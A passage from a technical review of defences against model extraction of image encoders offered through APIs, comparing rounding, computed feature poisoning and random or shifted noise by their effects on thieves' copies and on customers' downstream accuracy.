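Sha and colleagues repeated their top-k test with vectors rounded to between one and five decimals, and report a limited effect on both the target and the attacks. Wu and colleagues also repeated their own top-k test with rounded vectors, and found a minimal effect on TA and on the success of RDA.

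All three teams agree on how rounding affects the thief, but they seem to disagree on how much it harms customers. In the traffic-sign experiment, customers lost 8 to 10 points. The other two teams reported nothing close to that, but they published only charts, so "limited" could still mean a loss of a few points.

The tasks are a likely reason for the difference. Each team attacked a ResNet18 encoder that had been trained on CIFAR10 with the contrastive method SimCLR. But in the tests by Sha and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, customers sorted everyday objects and animals into ten classes, using pictures much like the encoder's training data. Traffic signs come in 43 types that can differ in small details, and rounding is more likely to blur those details. The teams' encoders may also have produced features on different scales, despite sharing a design. Either way, a provider can't conclude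 from an easy task that rounding to one decimal is safe for customers.

The thief had no way to correct for rounding in any of these tests. Anyone can spot rounding, though, because every number stops at the same decimal place. An attack such as *BESA*, which tries to detect and undo a perturbation before training the copy, could only weaken the defence.

### Why rounding worked better against simple classifiers

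Liu and colleagues borrowed rounding from research on attacks against classifiers, where it had worked somewhat better. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a thief could often calculate a simple model's parameters directly from its confidence scores.

Their clearest case is logistic regression, which gives each input number a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a score p between 0 and 1. A thief who knows p can reverse the conversion:

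w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here x is the input the thief chose, w is the list of unknown weights and β is the unknown constant. Each query therefore yields one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all. Across the test models, the attack took 41 queries on average, and the copies' scores differed from the originals' by less than a billionth.

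This method depends on precise scores. For example, a model with one input, a weight of 4 and a constant of −2 returns scores of 0.880797 and 0.997527 for the inputs 1 and 2, from which the thief recovers the weight and constant. If the API returns 0.881 and 0.998, the thief calculates a weight of 4.21 and a constant of −2.21. If it returns 0.88 and 1.00, the thief can't calculate either, because the second equation divides by zero. Rounding causes especially large errors when scores are near 0 or 1, where a tiny change in the score greatly changes its log-odds. The thief also has only as many equations as unknowns, so there is no extra data to correct the errors.

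Moderate rounding didn't stop the attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax models, which extend logistic regression to several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect, and BigML, one of the services they studied, already returned only five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than copying from labels alone.

Decision trees were more sensitive to rounding. A tree puts each input through a series of tests until the input reaches an end point, or leaf, that has its own label and confidence score. The thief used the score to recognise the leaf and work out which tests led there. Two leaves with scores of 0.9134 and 0.9127 can be told apart at four decimals, but at three decimals both return 0.913. For four of the six classification trees in the experiments, rounding to three or four decimals severely damaged the attack.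 For the other two, the attack kept working until the scores had only two decimals. Rounding the confidence scores did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because that number already identified the leaf.

Rounding offers much less protection when the thief trains a neural network on the scores. *ES Attack* (2020) found that, on image classifiers, rounding to two decimals affected none of the attacks, and the copies' best accuracy rose by 0.55% on average. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack but didn't defeat it. These classifiers returned ordinary class scores, so encoders' longer outputs can't be the only reason rounding protects them poorly, and how the thief uses the outputs must also matter.

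In the CIFAR10 experiment, the thief trained the copy with gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to bring the copy's vectors closer to the returned ones. No single feature has to be exact for this to work, and rounding errors that differ from image to image tend to cancel out over training. A thief doesn't solve for the encoder's original weights, and usually couldn't. Here, the thief had 2,500 vectors of 512 features, or 1.28 million numbers, while the target encoder had 11.2 million adjustable weights. The copy also had a different design, with 21.3 million weights, so its weights had no original values to match.

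Much of the information in a dataset can survive coarse rounding. Widrow and colleagues grouped the ages in the 1992 US census into ten-year bands and used only the band totals to reconstruct a smooth curve, which closely matched the original year-by-year figures. The bands hide each person's exact age but preserve the overall age distribution. Similarly, a copy can learn the overall pattern of an encoder's outputs from thousands of vectors that are each slightly wrong.

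## Feature poisoning, or perturbations computed to mislead a thief's training

Rounding errors vary from image to image and tend to cancel out while the thief trains a copy. With feature poisoning, the API instead computes, for each query, the small perturbation that would most increase the thief's training loss and adds it to the feature vector it returns. Liu and colleagues tested this defense on the same three encoders and traffic-sign task as truncation and rounding.

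### What the API computes

A thief trains a copy by making its loss as small as possible. The provider looks for the perturbation δ that makes the same loss as large as possible:

maximise over δ: d(fₜ(x) + δ, fₛ(x)) + λ · d(fₜ(x) + δ, fₛ(A(x))), with the size of δ at most ε

As in the thief's loss, fₜ(x) is the target encoder's clean vector and fₛ is the thief's encoder. The provider sets ε, the maximum distance between the returned vector and the clean one.

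Liu and colleagues measured the size of δ in two ways. An L2 limit caps its total length, so a large change to one feature leaves less room for changes to the others. An L∞ (L-infinity) limit applies to each feature separately, so all of them can move by the full ε at once. In a vector of 512 features, moving every feature by 0.1 gives δ a total length of 0.1 × √512, or 2.26.

The provider can't see the thief's encoder, so it trains a copy of its own, the stand-in encoder, to predict what the thief's would output. The whole procedure has five steps:

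1. Before any queries arrive, train the stand-in on the target encoder's vectors, as a thief would.
2. For each query, compute the target encoder's clean vector.
3. Run the stand-in on the input and on an altered version of it.
4. Find the δ within the limit that most increases the loss, using the stand-in's vectors in place of the thief's.
5. Return the clean vector plus δ.

Liu and colleagues gave the provider a large advantage by letting it train its stand-in with the thief's own settings, including the distance d, the weight λ and the types of alteration. Only the images differed, because the provider used the target encoder's training data. A real provider would have to guess the thief's settings and whether the thief uses this attack at all, since Cont-Steal and RDA train their copies with different losses.

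Poisoning also increases the computation needed to answer each query. The thief used a ResNet34 encoder, about twice the size of the target. If the stand-in is also a ResNet34 and processes two images per query, answering a query takes roughly five times as much computation as it would without poisoning. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) lists limited resources for defending at scale among the problems providers face.

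### The solution for one vector

The problem has an exact solution if the loss contains only the first distance and d is straight-line distance. Let r be the clean vector minus the stand-in's prediction. The returned vector differs from the prediction by r + δ, and the provider wants this difference to be as long as possible.

- Under an L2 limit, the length of r + δ can't exceed the length of r plus ε. It reaches that maximum when δ points the same way as r, so δ = ε · r / ‖r‖, where ‖r‖ is the length of r.
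- Under an L∞ limit, each feature contributes (rᵢ + δᵢ)² to the squared length. This is largest when δᵢ is ε for a positive rᵢ and −ε for a negative one.

In both cases, the API pushes the vector away from the stand-in's prediction. Suppose the clean vector is (3, 1), the stand-in predicts (2.4, 1.8), and ε is 0.5. Then r is (0.6, −0.8), with length 1. The L2 solution adds half of r, or (0.3, −0.4), and returns (3.3, 0.6). The L∞ solution adds (0.5, −0.5) and returns (3.5, 0.5). The distance from the prediction grows from 1 to 1.5 with the L2 solution and to 1.70 with the L∞ solution.

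When the loss includes both distances, δ has no such simple formula, so the API has to search for the best value numerically. Liu and colleagues set λ to 20, which gives the altered image 20 times the weight of the original, so δ points mostly away from the stand-in's vector for the altered image.

### Why a larger loss may not mean a worse copy

The objective measures the loss of a fixed encoder, but a thief's encoder adapts to the vectors it receives. Suppose an API added (0.3, −0.4) to every vector it returned. This could raise the loss of an existing copy considerably, but a new copy would learn the shifted vectors. A downstream classifier would work just as well on them, because they would all have shifted by the same amount.

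The provider wants a set of perturbations that leaves the thief with a bad encoder after training. Computing these exactly would mean training a new stand-in for every set of perturbations it considered. Maximising the loss of one fixed stand-in takes much less computation, but it doesn't measure how bad an encoder trained on the perturbed embeddings would be.

Another weakness of the L2 solution is that the poisoned vector at first trains the copy in the same direction as the clean vector would. At each step, training moves the copy's output toward the returned vector. If the copy currently outputs (2.4, 1.8), the clean vector pulls it in the direction (0.6, −0.8), and the poisoned vector (3.3, 0.6) pulls it in the same direction, (0.9, −1.2). With straight-line distance as the loss, even the change in the copy's weights is identical. The poison does harm only later, when the copy passes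 the clean vector and continues toward the poisoned one.

A provider could instead choose the perturbation that most changes the direction of the pull. The table compares the options for the same vector. The last row gives the largest possible change in direction within an L2 limit of 0.5.

| Vector returned | Distance from the prediction | Turn in the direction of the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: (3, 1) | 1 | 0° |
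| Largest loss, L2 limit: (3.3, 0.6) | 1.5 | 0° |
| Largest loss, L∞ limit: (3.5, 0.5) | 1.70 | 3° |
| Largest turn, L2 limit: (3.20, 1.46) | 0.87 | 30° |

The vector that misdirects training the most brings the loss below its clean value. A provider who maximised the loss would never choose it.

The provider trains the stand-in to match the target encoder, so r is the error that remains after training. This creates another difficulty, because the more accurate the stand-in, the smaller the errors that determine the direction of the push. If the stand-in were perfect, r would be zero and every direction would increase the loss equally.

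The thief's encoder starts from different random weights than the stand-in and trains on different images, so it may make different errors. Suppose it predicts (3.4, 0.5) for the image in the example. The clean vector is 0.64 away, but the poisoned vector (3.3, 0.6) is 0.14 away, so the poison lowers the thief's loss. Poisoning works better if some details are hard for every copy to learn, because the stand-in and the thief's encoder will then make similar errors.

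### What poisoning did to customers and thieves

The next two tables give Liu and colleagues' results. As before, the thief did not try to correct the vectors, and the last figure in each cell is the selectivity.

| L2 limit | STL10: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity | Food101: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity | CIFAR10: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 74.97 / 74.57 / 0 | 79.69 / 78.12 / 0 | 80.67 / 79.43 / 0 |
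| 1 | 73.37 / 75.19 / −2.2 | 78.13 / 75.07 / 1.5 | 80.73 / 74.14 / 5.4 |
| 3 | 73.59 / 73.70 / −0.5 | 74.11 / 72.79 / −0.3 | 82.43 / 71.12 / 10.1 |
| 5 | 67.51 / 71.19 / −4.1 | 73.49 / 71.70 / 0.2 | 80.44 / 72.85 / 6.4 |
| 7 | 60.84 / 60.83 / −0.4 | 63.32 / 61.50 / 0.3 | 75.81 / 68.38 / 6.2 |
| 10 | 48.28 / 53.41 / −5.5 | 48.14 / 51.68 / −5.1 | 66.91 / 57.56 / 8.1 |

| L∞ limit | STL10: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity | Food101: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity | CIFAR10: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity |
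|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.01 / 74.67 / −4.1 | 76.87 / 75.52 / −0.2 | 79.29 / 77.96 / 0.1 |
| 0.03 | 64.60 / 65.59 / −1.4 | 69.59 / 69.93 / −1.9 | 74.18 / 71.25 / 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 60.26 / 56.73 / 3.1 | 64.43 / 58.24 / 4.6 | 70.75 / 56.52 / 13.0 |
| 0.07 | 55.45 / 48.30 / 6.8 | 58.04 / 50.24 / 6.2 | 65.61 / 50.13 / 14.2 |
| 0.1 | 49.60 / 42.65 / 6.6 | 49.49 / 42.07 / 5.9 | 56.92 / 40.27 / 15.4 |

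Poisoning can do great damage to a copy, but it usually harms customers too. With the Food101 encoder and an L∞ limit of 0.1, SA fell from 78.12% to 42.07%. TA fell from 79.69% to 49.49%, so the customer's classifier misread about half of the traffic signs. *BESA* cites the drop in SA but not the drop in TA.

Liu and colleagues conclude that poisoning degrades the stolen encoder by degrading the target encoder. This fits the STL10 and Food101 results under L2 limits well, since selectivity was never above 1.5 points. On CIFAR10, however, L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5 lowered SA by 5 to 8 points, while TA stayed about the same or rose slightly.

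The provider's best result was on CIFAR10 with an L2 limit of 3. Poisoning lowered SA from 79.43% to 71.12% and raised TA from 80.67% to 82.43%, so customers lost no accuracy. The thief could have trained an encoder with 71.40% accuracy without any queries, so stealing gave it no advantage.

However, this result comes from one setting on one encoder and may be partly due to chance. SA was only 0.28 points below the free alternative, and it went back up to 72.85% when the limit rose to 5. The rise in TA is also within the roughly 2 points that chance seemed to account for in the rounding experiment. With the same limit of 3, the STL10 thief lost less than 1 point, and on Food101 the customer lost slightly more than the thief.

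Two other CIFAR10 settings also brought SA below 71.40% while TA stayed above it, but customers lost more accuracy. With an L2 limit of 7, SA was 68.38% and customers lost 4.9 points. With an L∞ limit of 0.03, SA was 71.25% and they lost 6.5 points. L∞ limits of 0.05 and above gave the highest selectivity on CIFAR10, 13 to 15 points, but these settings are no use because TA also fell below the free alternative.

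It isn't clear why CIFAR10 gave better results than the other two. The thief had only 2,500 images there, about half as many as for the other encoders, and so had less data for averaging out the perturbations. The customer had the same labelled photographs in every case.

The choice of limit mattered more than the size of the perturbation. Any perturbation within an L∞ limit of 0.1 has a length of at most 2.26, so it also fits within an L2 limit of 3. The best perturbation under that L2 limit must therefore increase the stand-in's loss at least as much. Yet on CIFAR10, SA was 71.12% under the L2 limit and 40.27% under the L∞ limit. Unless the search for δ went badly wrong, the loss that the provider maximises poorly predicts the harm to a copy.

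One explanation is that an L2 perturbation barely changes the direction of training, as in the worked example, while an L∞ perturbation changes it more. An L∞ perturbation also changes small features by as much as large ones. Many features of these encoders may be smaller than 0.1, and a change of that size would obscure them for both the thief and the customer.

Rounding to one decimal also moves no feature by more than 0.05, but it lowered the thief's score by at most 2.4 points, compared with 18 to 23 points for poisoning with an L∞ limit of 0.05. Part of the difference must come from the size of the perturbations, since poisoning normally moves every feature by the full 0.05 and rounding moves most of them less. Liu and colleagues did not test random perturbations of the same size, so we can't tell from their results how much the computed direction added.

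### Prediction poisoning for classifiers

Feature poisoning is based on an earlier defence that worked much better. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) protected classifiers by altering their confidence scores to change the direction of the thief's training. They measured harm as the angle between the updates to the thief's weights produced by the original and altered scores. The API makes this angle as large as it can within a limit on the total change to the scores.

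For each query, the API works through these steps:

1. Compute the honest scores for all K labels.
2. Use a stand-in classifier to calculate, for each label, how the weights would change if training made that label more likely.
3. Consider K extreme answers, each giving 100% to a single label, and pick the one whose update differs most in direction from the honest update.
4. Mix the honest scores with this extreme answer until the total change reaches the limit.

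The photograph's honest scores are 0.71 for a stop sign, 0.22 for a yield sign and 0.07 for a speed limit sign. If the most misleading extreme answer is "speed limit" and the total change is limited to 0.4, the API returns 0.557, 0.173 and 0.270. The top label is still "stop sign", but these scores train the thief's copy to treat stop signs as quite similar to speed limit signs.

On handwritten digits, this lowered the provider's accuracy by less than 1 point and the strongest attack's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8%. On a task with 200 bird species, the provider's accuracy fell by 2 points and the thief's by about 23, from 65.1% to 41.9%. On CIFAR10, at settings that kept the provider's accuracy within 10% of its original value, the thief's update turned by an average of 24.9° when the provider knew the thief's weights.

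Orekondy and colleagues also tried two versions that don't use the weight updates. Picking the extreme answer at random worked poorly. Maximising the angle between the score vectors, without a stand-in, worked slightly better, and the full method beat both. Feature poisoning uses a stand-in's output vectors but not its weight updates, so it leaves out the part of prediction poisoning that proved crucial in these tests.

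The two sets of results differ in another way that favours the classifier's provider. Orekondy and colleagues tested each stolen classifier as the thief had trained it, whereas the thief of an encoder trains a new downstream classifier on top of the copy, using correct labels, which can compensate for some consistent errors in the vectors. But a classifier thief can discard the altered scores and train on the top label alone, which an encoder thief cannot do because a feature vector has no top label. This was the best countermeasure Orekondy and colleagues found, although the thief still lost 9 points.

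*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) describes an earlier classifier defence that is closer to feature poisoning because it also maximises the copy's loss. It adds a layer that perturbs the scores but keeps the top label, and it assumes that the stolen model is already a perfect copy. This assumption makes sense for confidence scores, because the usual loss still rises when the scores shift toward labels to which the copy assigns low probability. But it makes r zero for feature vectors, so the provider has no reason to prefer any direction.

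### Choosing a better stand-in

Research on classifiers also suggests that Liu and colleagues' stand-in could be improved. Orekondy and colleagues got their best results from an untrained stand-in with random weights. They suspected that a model with a high loss is more useful for finding which direction of perturbation harms the thief's training.

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, found the opposite. Perturbations computed with an untrained stand-in had little of the intended effect on the thief's model. Those computed with a stand-in trained on the thief's queries worked much better, particularly if training stopped after 10 passes over the data instead of 50. They suggest trained stand-ins looked worse in the earlier work because Orekondy and colleagues trained theirs on the provider's data.

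Liu and colleagues also trained their stand-in on the provider's data, using the thief's full training schedule. Training it on the thief's queries might have made the poison stronger, but in practice a provider receives those queries one at a time, mixed with other users' queries, and has to answer the early ones before the stand-in has learned from them. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the thief sends all its queries in one batch.

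An untrained stand-in would probably be useless for feature poisoning because a network with random weights tends to output similar vectors for all images. Poisoning would then push every vector away from nearly the same point, spreading them out in an orderly way that a copy could easily learn.

A wrong guess about the thief's network design may matter less. Mazeika and colleagues computed perturbations with one kind of image network and tested them on a thief who used another, and the defence was almost as strong. They didn't test a thief with a different training loss, which is harder for an encoder's provider to guess.

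When the API computes each perturbation separately, the perturbation for one image may move the thief's weights one way and the next may move them back. Mazeika and colleagues' main improvement was to fix one direction for the weights in advance and perturb every answer to move them that way, so that the small effects add up.

They compared the methods on a CIFAR10 classifier, at settings that lowered the provider's accuracy by 1 point. The thief's error rate was 9.0% with no defence, 12.6% with the method of Orekondy and colleagues and 16.4% with the coordinated one. Feature poisoning does not coordinate its perturbations this way. Training also tends to bring a stand-in's average error close to zero, so perturbations along those errors point in many different directions and are likely to cancel out.

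### Protecting the customer in the same calculation

Nothing in Liu and colleagues' objective refers to the customer, whose only protection is the limit ε. Dziedzic and colleagues express the two-sided version, which also protects the customer, as a comparison of four weight updates, where y is the clean vector and ỹ the perturbed one:

- a and b are the updates to the thief's encoder when it trains on y and on ỹ.
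- c and d are the updates to the customer's downstream classifier when it trains on y and on ỹ.

The provider has to choose the ỹ that makes a and b as different as possible while keeping c and d as similar as possible. If the thief uses squared distance, the first pair has a simple form:

a = (2/n) · Jᵀ(y − F(x)) and b = (2/n) · Jᵀ(ỹ − F(x))

Here F is the stand-in encoder, n is the number of features, and J is a table of how much each feature changes when each weight changes. The formula also confirms that the L2 solution is weak, because that solution makes ỹ − F(x) a longer version of y − F(x), so b points in the same direction as a. By this measure, an L2 push computed from the stand-in's prediction does nothing to mislead an encoder that matches the stand-in.

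Estimating the customer's updates takes a similar calculation, with a stand-in for the downstream classifier and the customer's labels. The provider must also assume one loss function for the thief and another for the customer. Since the API never receives labels, Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that a provider could plan for several likely tasks or require customers to declare a task in advance. Both options reduce the appeal of an encoder that customers could otherwise use for anything.

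In the worked example, suppose a customer's classifier uses only the first feature. A provider that knew this could leave that feature alone and use the whole L2 budget of 0.5 on the second, returning (3, 0.5). This output is 1.43 from the stand-in's prediction, close to the 1.5 the provider could reach if it could change both features, and the customer's classifications don't change. If another customer's classifier uses the second feature, the provider has no harmless perturbation left.

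Real vectors have hundreds of features, so there is more room to satisfy several customers at once, but only if the provider knows which features, or combinations of features, their classifiers use. Dziedzic and colleagues did not build this defence. They call the calculation complicated and computationally demanding. For a ResNet34 stand-in with 512 features, J alone would hold about 11 billion numbers for every query.

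Computing the perturbations takes substantial time for classifiers too. The method of Orekondy and colleagues raised the time per query from 1.9 to 8.6 milliseconds with 10 labels, and from 4.9 to 816 milliseconds with 256 labels. Mazeika and colleagues avoided computing the whole table, using about as much computation as running the stand-in three more times per query. Their shortcut would help with the thief's half of the problem, but it doesn't supply the customer's labels.

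### Work in 2025 and 2026

More recent computed defences protect classifiers and language models rather than encoders. *MISLEADER* (2025) addresses the problem that raising a thief's training loss doesn't necessarily ruin the copy. Its two-level objective accounts for the thief training on whatever the provider returns. The provider trains a replacement for the original model, balancing accuracy for customers against how well the thief's copy performs. The published method combines several such models and trains them with correct labels, which an encoder's provider usually doesn't have.

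*ADS-C* (2026) also uses a stand-in, which it calls a hidden proxy student. It builds on a method that uses this model to choose, for each query, the perturbation direction that would most harm a copy. It notes that thieves can train a model to reverse simpler defences that always transform the output in the same way.

*BESA* applies this kind of recovery to encoders. However, its "noise poisoning" is random noise, so its experiments don't show whether a thief could undo a computed perturbation.

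A provider protecting a language model has to perturb words instead of numbers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that earlier methods, which choose words to maximise a copy's loss, sometimes produce nonsense or slip into another language. A reader can notice such errors, but a poisoned feature vector looks like any other list of numbers, and a customer may not discover the damage until the downstream classifier starts making mistakes.

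## Random noise and how it differs from poisoning

A provider can also add random noise to every feature vector its API returns. This requires no predictions about the thief, no stand-in encoder, and almost no extra computation.

### What the API adds

For each query, the API runs the target encoder on the input x and returns

fₜ(x) + z

where z is a list of random numbers, one for each feature. They usually follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve. The provider chooses its mean, usually zero, and its standard deviation σ, which sets the typical size of each number. The numbers don't depend on the image, on each other or on the thief's loss.

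Feature poisoning strictly limits the size of the perturbation. Random noise has no such limit, but its length hardly varies when there are many features. For 512 features and zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ, the length is close to σ × √512, or 22.6σ. At σ = 1, about 95% of noise vectors are between 21.2 and 24.0 long.

Random noise differs from poisoning mainly in its direction. In the worked example for poisoning, the clean vector was 1 away from the stand-in's prediction, and a computed perturbation of length 0.5 increased the distance to 1.5. A random perturbation of the same length is as likely to point toward the prediction as away from it, so the distance typically increases to only √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. Noise is also spread over all the features. If it has length 10 in 512 dimensions, its component along any one direction is typically only about 0.44, while a computed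 perturbation of the same length can lie entirely along a chosen direction.

Some later papers mix up the two defences. *BESA* uses the name "noise poisoning" for random Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.2, although its review of earlier work correctly describes feature poisoning as carefully crafted. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, by Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), credits three earlier papers with the idea of adding noise to every vector, but in one of them, by Liu and colleagues, the only added perturbation was computed, not random.

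Noise with a variance of 0.2 has a σ of 0.447 and, with 512 features, a length of √(0.2 × 512), or 10.1. That is about the largest L2 limit that Liu and colleagues tried, at which customers lost 14 to 32 points to poisoning. Random noise of the same length won't necessarily do the same harm, because its direction is different.

As with rounding, the effect depends on the scale of the features. The same variance would add noise with a length of 17.5 to one of OpenAI's 1,536-feature vectors, which have a length of one, and would overwhelm it. Dubiński and colleagues tested two image encoders, SimSiam and DINO. DINO's vectors are about 1,000 times longer than SimSiam's, so they had to make the noise 1,000 times larger for DINO.

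### Why zero-mean noise is weak against a thief

Suppose a thief trains a copy, fₛ, to minimise the squared distance to the returned vectors. Averaged over the noise, the loss for one image is

‖fₜ(x) − fₛ(x)‖² + dσ²

where d is the number of features. The second term is the same for every possible copy. The noise therefore raises the loss without changing which copy has the lowest loss, and that is still one that matches the clean vectors. Straight-line and cosine distance lead to the same answer, because the noise is equally likely to push in any direction.

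A real thief has a limited number of noisy vectors. Averaging n vectors for the same image, each with independent noise, reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each feature from σ to σ/√n. The table applies this formula to three attacks with σ = 1 and 512 features.

| Attack | Noisy vectors per image | Noise left in each feature | Length of the remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One saved vector, as in Liu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 22.6 |
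| RDA | 10 | 0.32 | 7.2 |
| Cont-Steal, 100 passes over the data | 100 | 0.10 | 2.3 |

RDA computes this average before training, while Cont-Steal gets a similar effect by sending new queries in every pass. Both send altered versions of each image, so the averages also include small real differences between the versions.

A thief who saves one vector per image can average out the noise only across similar images, and a network with millions of weights might instead memorise the error in each saved vector. Noise should therefore work best against this attack, which needs the fewest queries.

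The customer can average during training too. In the traffic-sign example, there are about 912 photographs of each type, so averaging the vectors for one type reduces the noise to about 3% of σ. But for each new photograph the customer wants to classify, they receive a single vector with the full noise. A thief avoids this noise by using the stolen encoder.

Suppose two types of sign have clean vectors that are 2 apart, and a classifier assigns each photograph to the nearer one. Noise causes a mistake when it moves the vector by more than 1 toward the wrong type. This happens for 1.3% of photographs at σ = 0.447, 16% at σ = 1 and 46% at σ = 10, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

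### Redrawn and fixed noise

All of this assumes that the API draws new noise for every query. A thief can check this by sending the same image twice. With 512 features and a variance of 0.2, the two embeddings would be about 14 apart, and the thief could use that distance to estimate σ. At Clarifai's price, the test would cost less than a cent.

If the noise is redrawn for every query, customers can average it out too. In the two-sign example at σ = 1, a customer who bought ten vectors for each photograph and averaged them would cut the error rate from 16% to 0.08%. But they would have to keep paying ten times as much per prediction, while a thief pays for repeated queries only until the copy is trained.

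A provider could instead fix the noise for each input, for example by seeding the random number generator with a secret key and the image file. Repeating a query would then return the same vector, so averaging the repeats would not remove any noise. However, a thief could change one pixel to get new noise with almost the same clean vector. RDA and Cont-Steal already send altered images, which would have this effect.

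To prevent this, the provider would have to give similar images similar noise. The noise would then follow a pattern that a copy could learn along with the encoder, and the copy's vectors would be distorted in much the same way as the customers'. The thief's and the customers' losses might then be more equal, but there is no obvious reason the thief would lose more.

Fixed noise doesn't help customers with new photographs either, because each new embedding has noise that the classifier has not seen. Customers also can't remove this noise by averaging repeated queries.

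### Noise with a constant shift

Dziedzic and colleagues tested noise with a mean of zero and noise with a mean of 10, which adds about 10 to every feature of every vector, plus a random part. The thief sent 9,000 images to an encoder trained on CIFAR10 and trained its copy to minimize squared error. CIFAR10 was also the downstream task. The last number in each table cell is the selectivity.

| σ | Mean 0: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity | Mean 10: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity |
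|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7 / 66.3 / 0 | 67.1 / 66.3 / 0 |
| 1 | 63.9 / 64.8 / −1.3 | 65.7 / 56.9 / 8.0 |
| 2 | 67.2 / 66.5 / 0.3 | 67.9 / 56.8 / 10.3 |
| 3 | 65.0 / 65.5 / −0.9 | 64.0 / 56.9 / 6.3 |
| 4 | 63.1 / 63.4 / −0.7 | 62.2 / 55.8 / 5.6 |

When the noise had a mean of zero, the customer and the thief stayed within 1 point of each other at every noise level. When it had a mean of 10 and σ = 1, the thief lost 9.4 points and the customer only 1.4. At σ = 2, selectivity reached 10.3, about as high as feature poisoning achieved without harming customers.

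Dziedzic and colleagues write that more noise harms the thief while the customer's accuracy stays relatively constant. The results with a mean of 10 don't fit this well. The thief's accuracy hardly changed between σ = 1 and σ = 3, while the customer's had fallen by 4.9 points by σ = 4.

The constant shift probably accounted for most of the points the thief lost. With the same random variation, the thief lost at most 2.9 points without the shift and at least 9.4 with it. This is an inference, because they don't appear to have tested a shift without noise. The σ = 0 row seems to mean no perturbation at all, since SA there is the same in both halves of the table, and they also describe σ = 0 as "no noise" in a related experiment with a listed mean of 1,000.

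A customer's classifier can adjust to a constant shift, as in the earlier example of adding (0.3, −0.4) to every vector, but the thief has to train a whole network to output the shifted numbers. In 512 dimensions, the shift has a length of 226, ten times that of the noise at σ = 1, so at first the copy would mostly learn the shift. Dziedzic and colleagues trained their copies using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, which limits the change in any weight to roughly 0.0001 per step. Raising a single weight by 10 would therefore take about 100,000 steps, or about 700 passes over 9,000 images in batches of 64. The network would need fewer steps because it can adjust many weights at once, but the low learning rate may explain much of the damage.

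If so, a thief could undo most of it before training by subtracting the average of all the returned vectors from each one. The thief would then train a copy whose last layer can output negative numbers. The thief wouldn't need to know the exact shift, because a downstream classifier can adjust for any constant that remains. This would leave only the zero-mean noise, which did little harm in the same experiment. The shift is also easy to notice, since every feature would average around 10 or more.

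Dziedzic and colleagues describe their thief as "non-adaptive", meaning it did not try this. They call the result a good starting point but say a provider would need a better method to widen the gap between thieves and customers.

### Other tests of zero-mean noise

Sha and colleagues tested noise against Cont-Steal with the same encoder and STL10 task they used to test truncation and rounding. As they raised σ from 0 to 10, the thief's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 41.0%, while the customer's fell from 73.4% to 9.8%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The selectivity was −31.7.

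The averaging argument predicts a gap in this direction, because Cont-Steal gets new noise in every pass while the customer gets one noisy vector per prediction. But averaging may not account for all of the 41.0%. Cont-Steal also trains the copy to produce distinct vectors for different images, so the copy learns something regardless of what the API returns. The thief then trains a classifier on correct labels, which can beat random guessing even with a poor encoder. Training another copy on pure noise would have shown how much of the stolen copy's accuracy came from the target.

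Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with RDA, where zero-mean noise weakened the theft but reduced the target encoder's usefulness more. They published the result only as a chart.

Dubiński and colleagues compared their own defence, which adds noise mainly for suspicious accounts, with a "static" baseline that adds the same amount for every user. The thief sent 50,000 ImageNet pictures to a SimSiam encoder that had been trained on ImageNet and outputs 2,048 features. The table shows accuracy without noise and at σ = 10.

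| Downstream task | TA (%), no noise / σ = 10 | SA (%), no noise / σ = 10 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 90.41 / 65.11 | 65.2 / 36.32 | 3.6 |
| STL10 | 95.08 / 76.37 | 64.9 / 32.59 | 13.6 |
| House numbers | 75.47 / 33.23 | 63.1 / 20.59 | 0.3 |
| Clothing | 91.22 / 65.83 | 88.5 / 74.94 | −11.8 |

Dubiński and colleagues conclude that static noise harms customers and thieves equally. That is about right on average, since customers lost 27.9 points and the thief lost 29.3, but the balance varied widely between tasks. On STL10, customers lost nearly 19 points, which makes the result less favorable to the provider than it looks.

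The customers' accuracy in this test is surprisingly high, at 65.11% on CIFAR10. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dubiński and colleagues say that accuracy on these tasks drops to 10% at a σ of roughly 0.5, and the noise here is 20 times larger. The customers' classifiers may have been trained on noisy vectors but tested on clean ones, which could also explain why customers in the experiment by Dziedzic and colleagues lost so little accuracy at σ = 4. If both tests were run this way, they understate the harm to customers, who in practice would face noise at every prediction.

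The results at σ = 0.1 allow a rough comparison with feature poisoning. With 2,048 features, this noise has an L2 norm of about 4.5, and neither the thief nor the customers lost as much as 1 point on any task. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the thief lost 3 to 7 points when poisoning had an L2 limit of 5. The difference may arise because poisoning uses a computed direction rather than a random one, but the encoders may also have had features on different scales, and the thief facing noise had 50,000 images, compared with 5,250 or fewer for the thief facing poison. Separating these effects would require adding random and computed perturbations of the same length to the same encoder's vectors and running the same attack on both.

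## What perturbed embeddings cost customers in search and other uses

Researchers who test these defences usually measure usefulness to customers by the accuracy of a downstream classifier, but many customers never train one. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, lists search first among common uses, followed by clustering, recommendations, anomaly detection, measuring diversity and classification. A perturbation that barely affects a classifier can do more damage to the other uses, so classifier accuracy may understate the harm to customers.

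### What customers without a classifier need

A customer who runs a search system needs the results in the right order. Halving every similarity between the query and the documents would not change that order, but a tiny change in the similarities can move one document above another.

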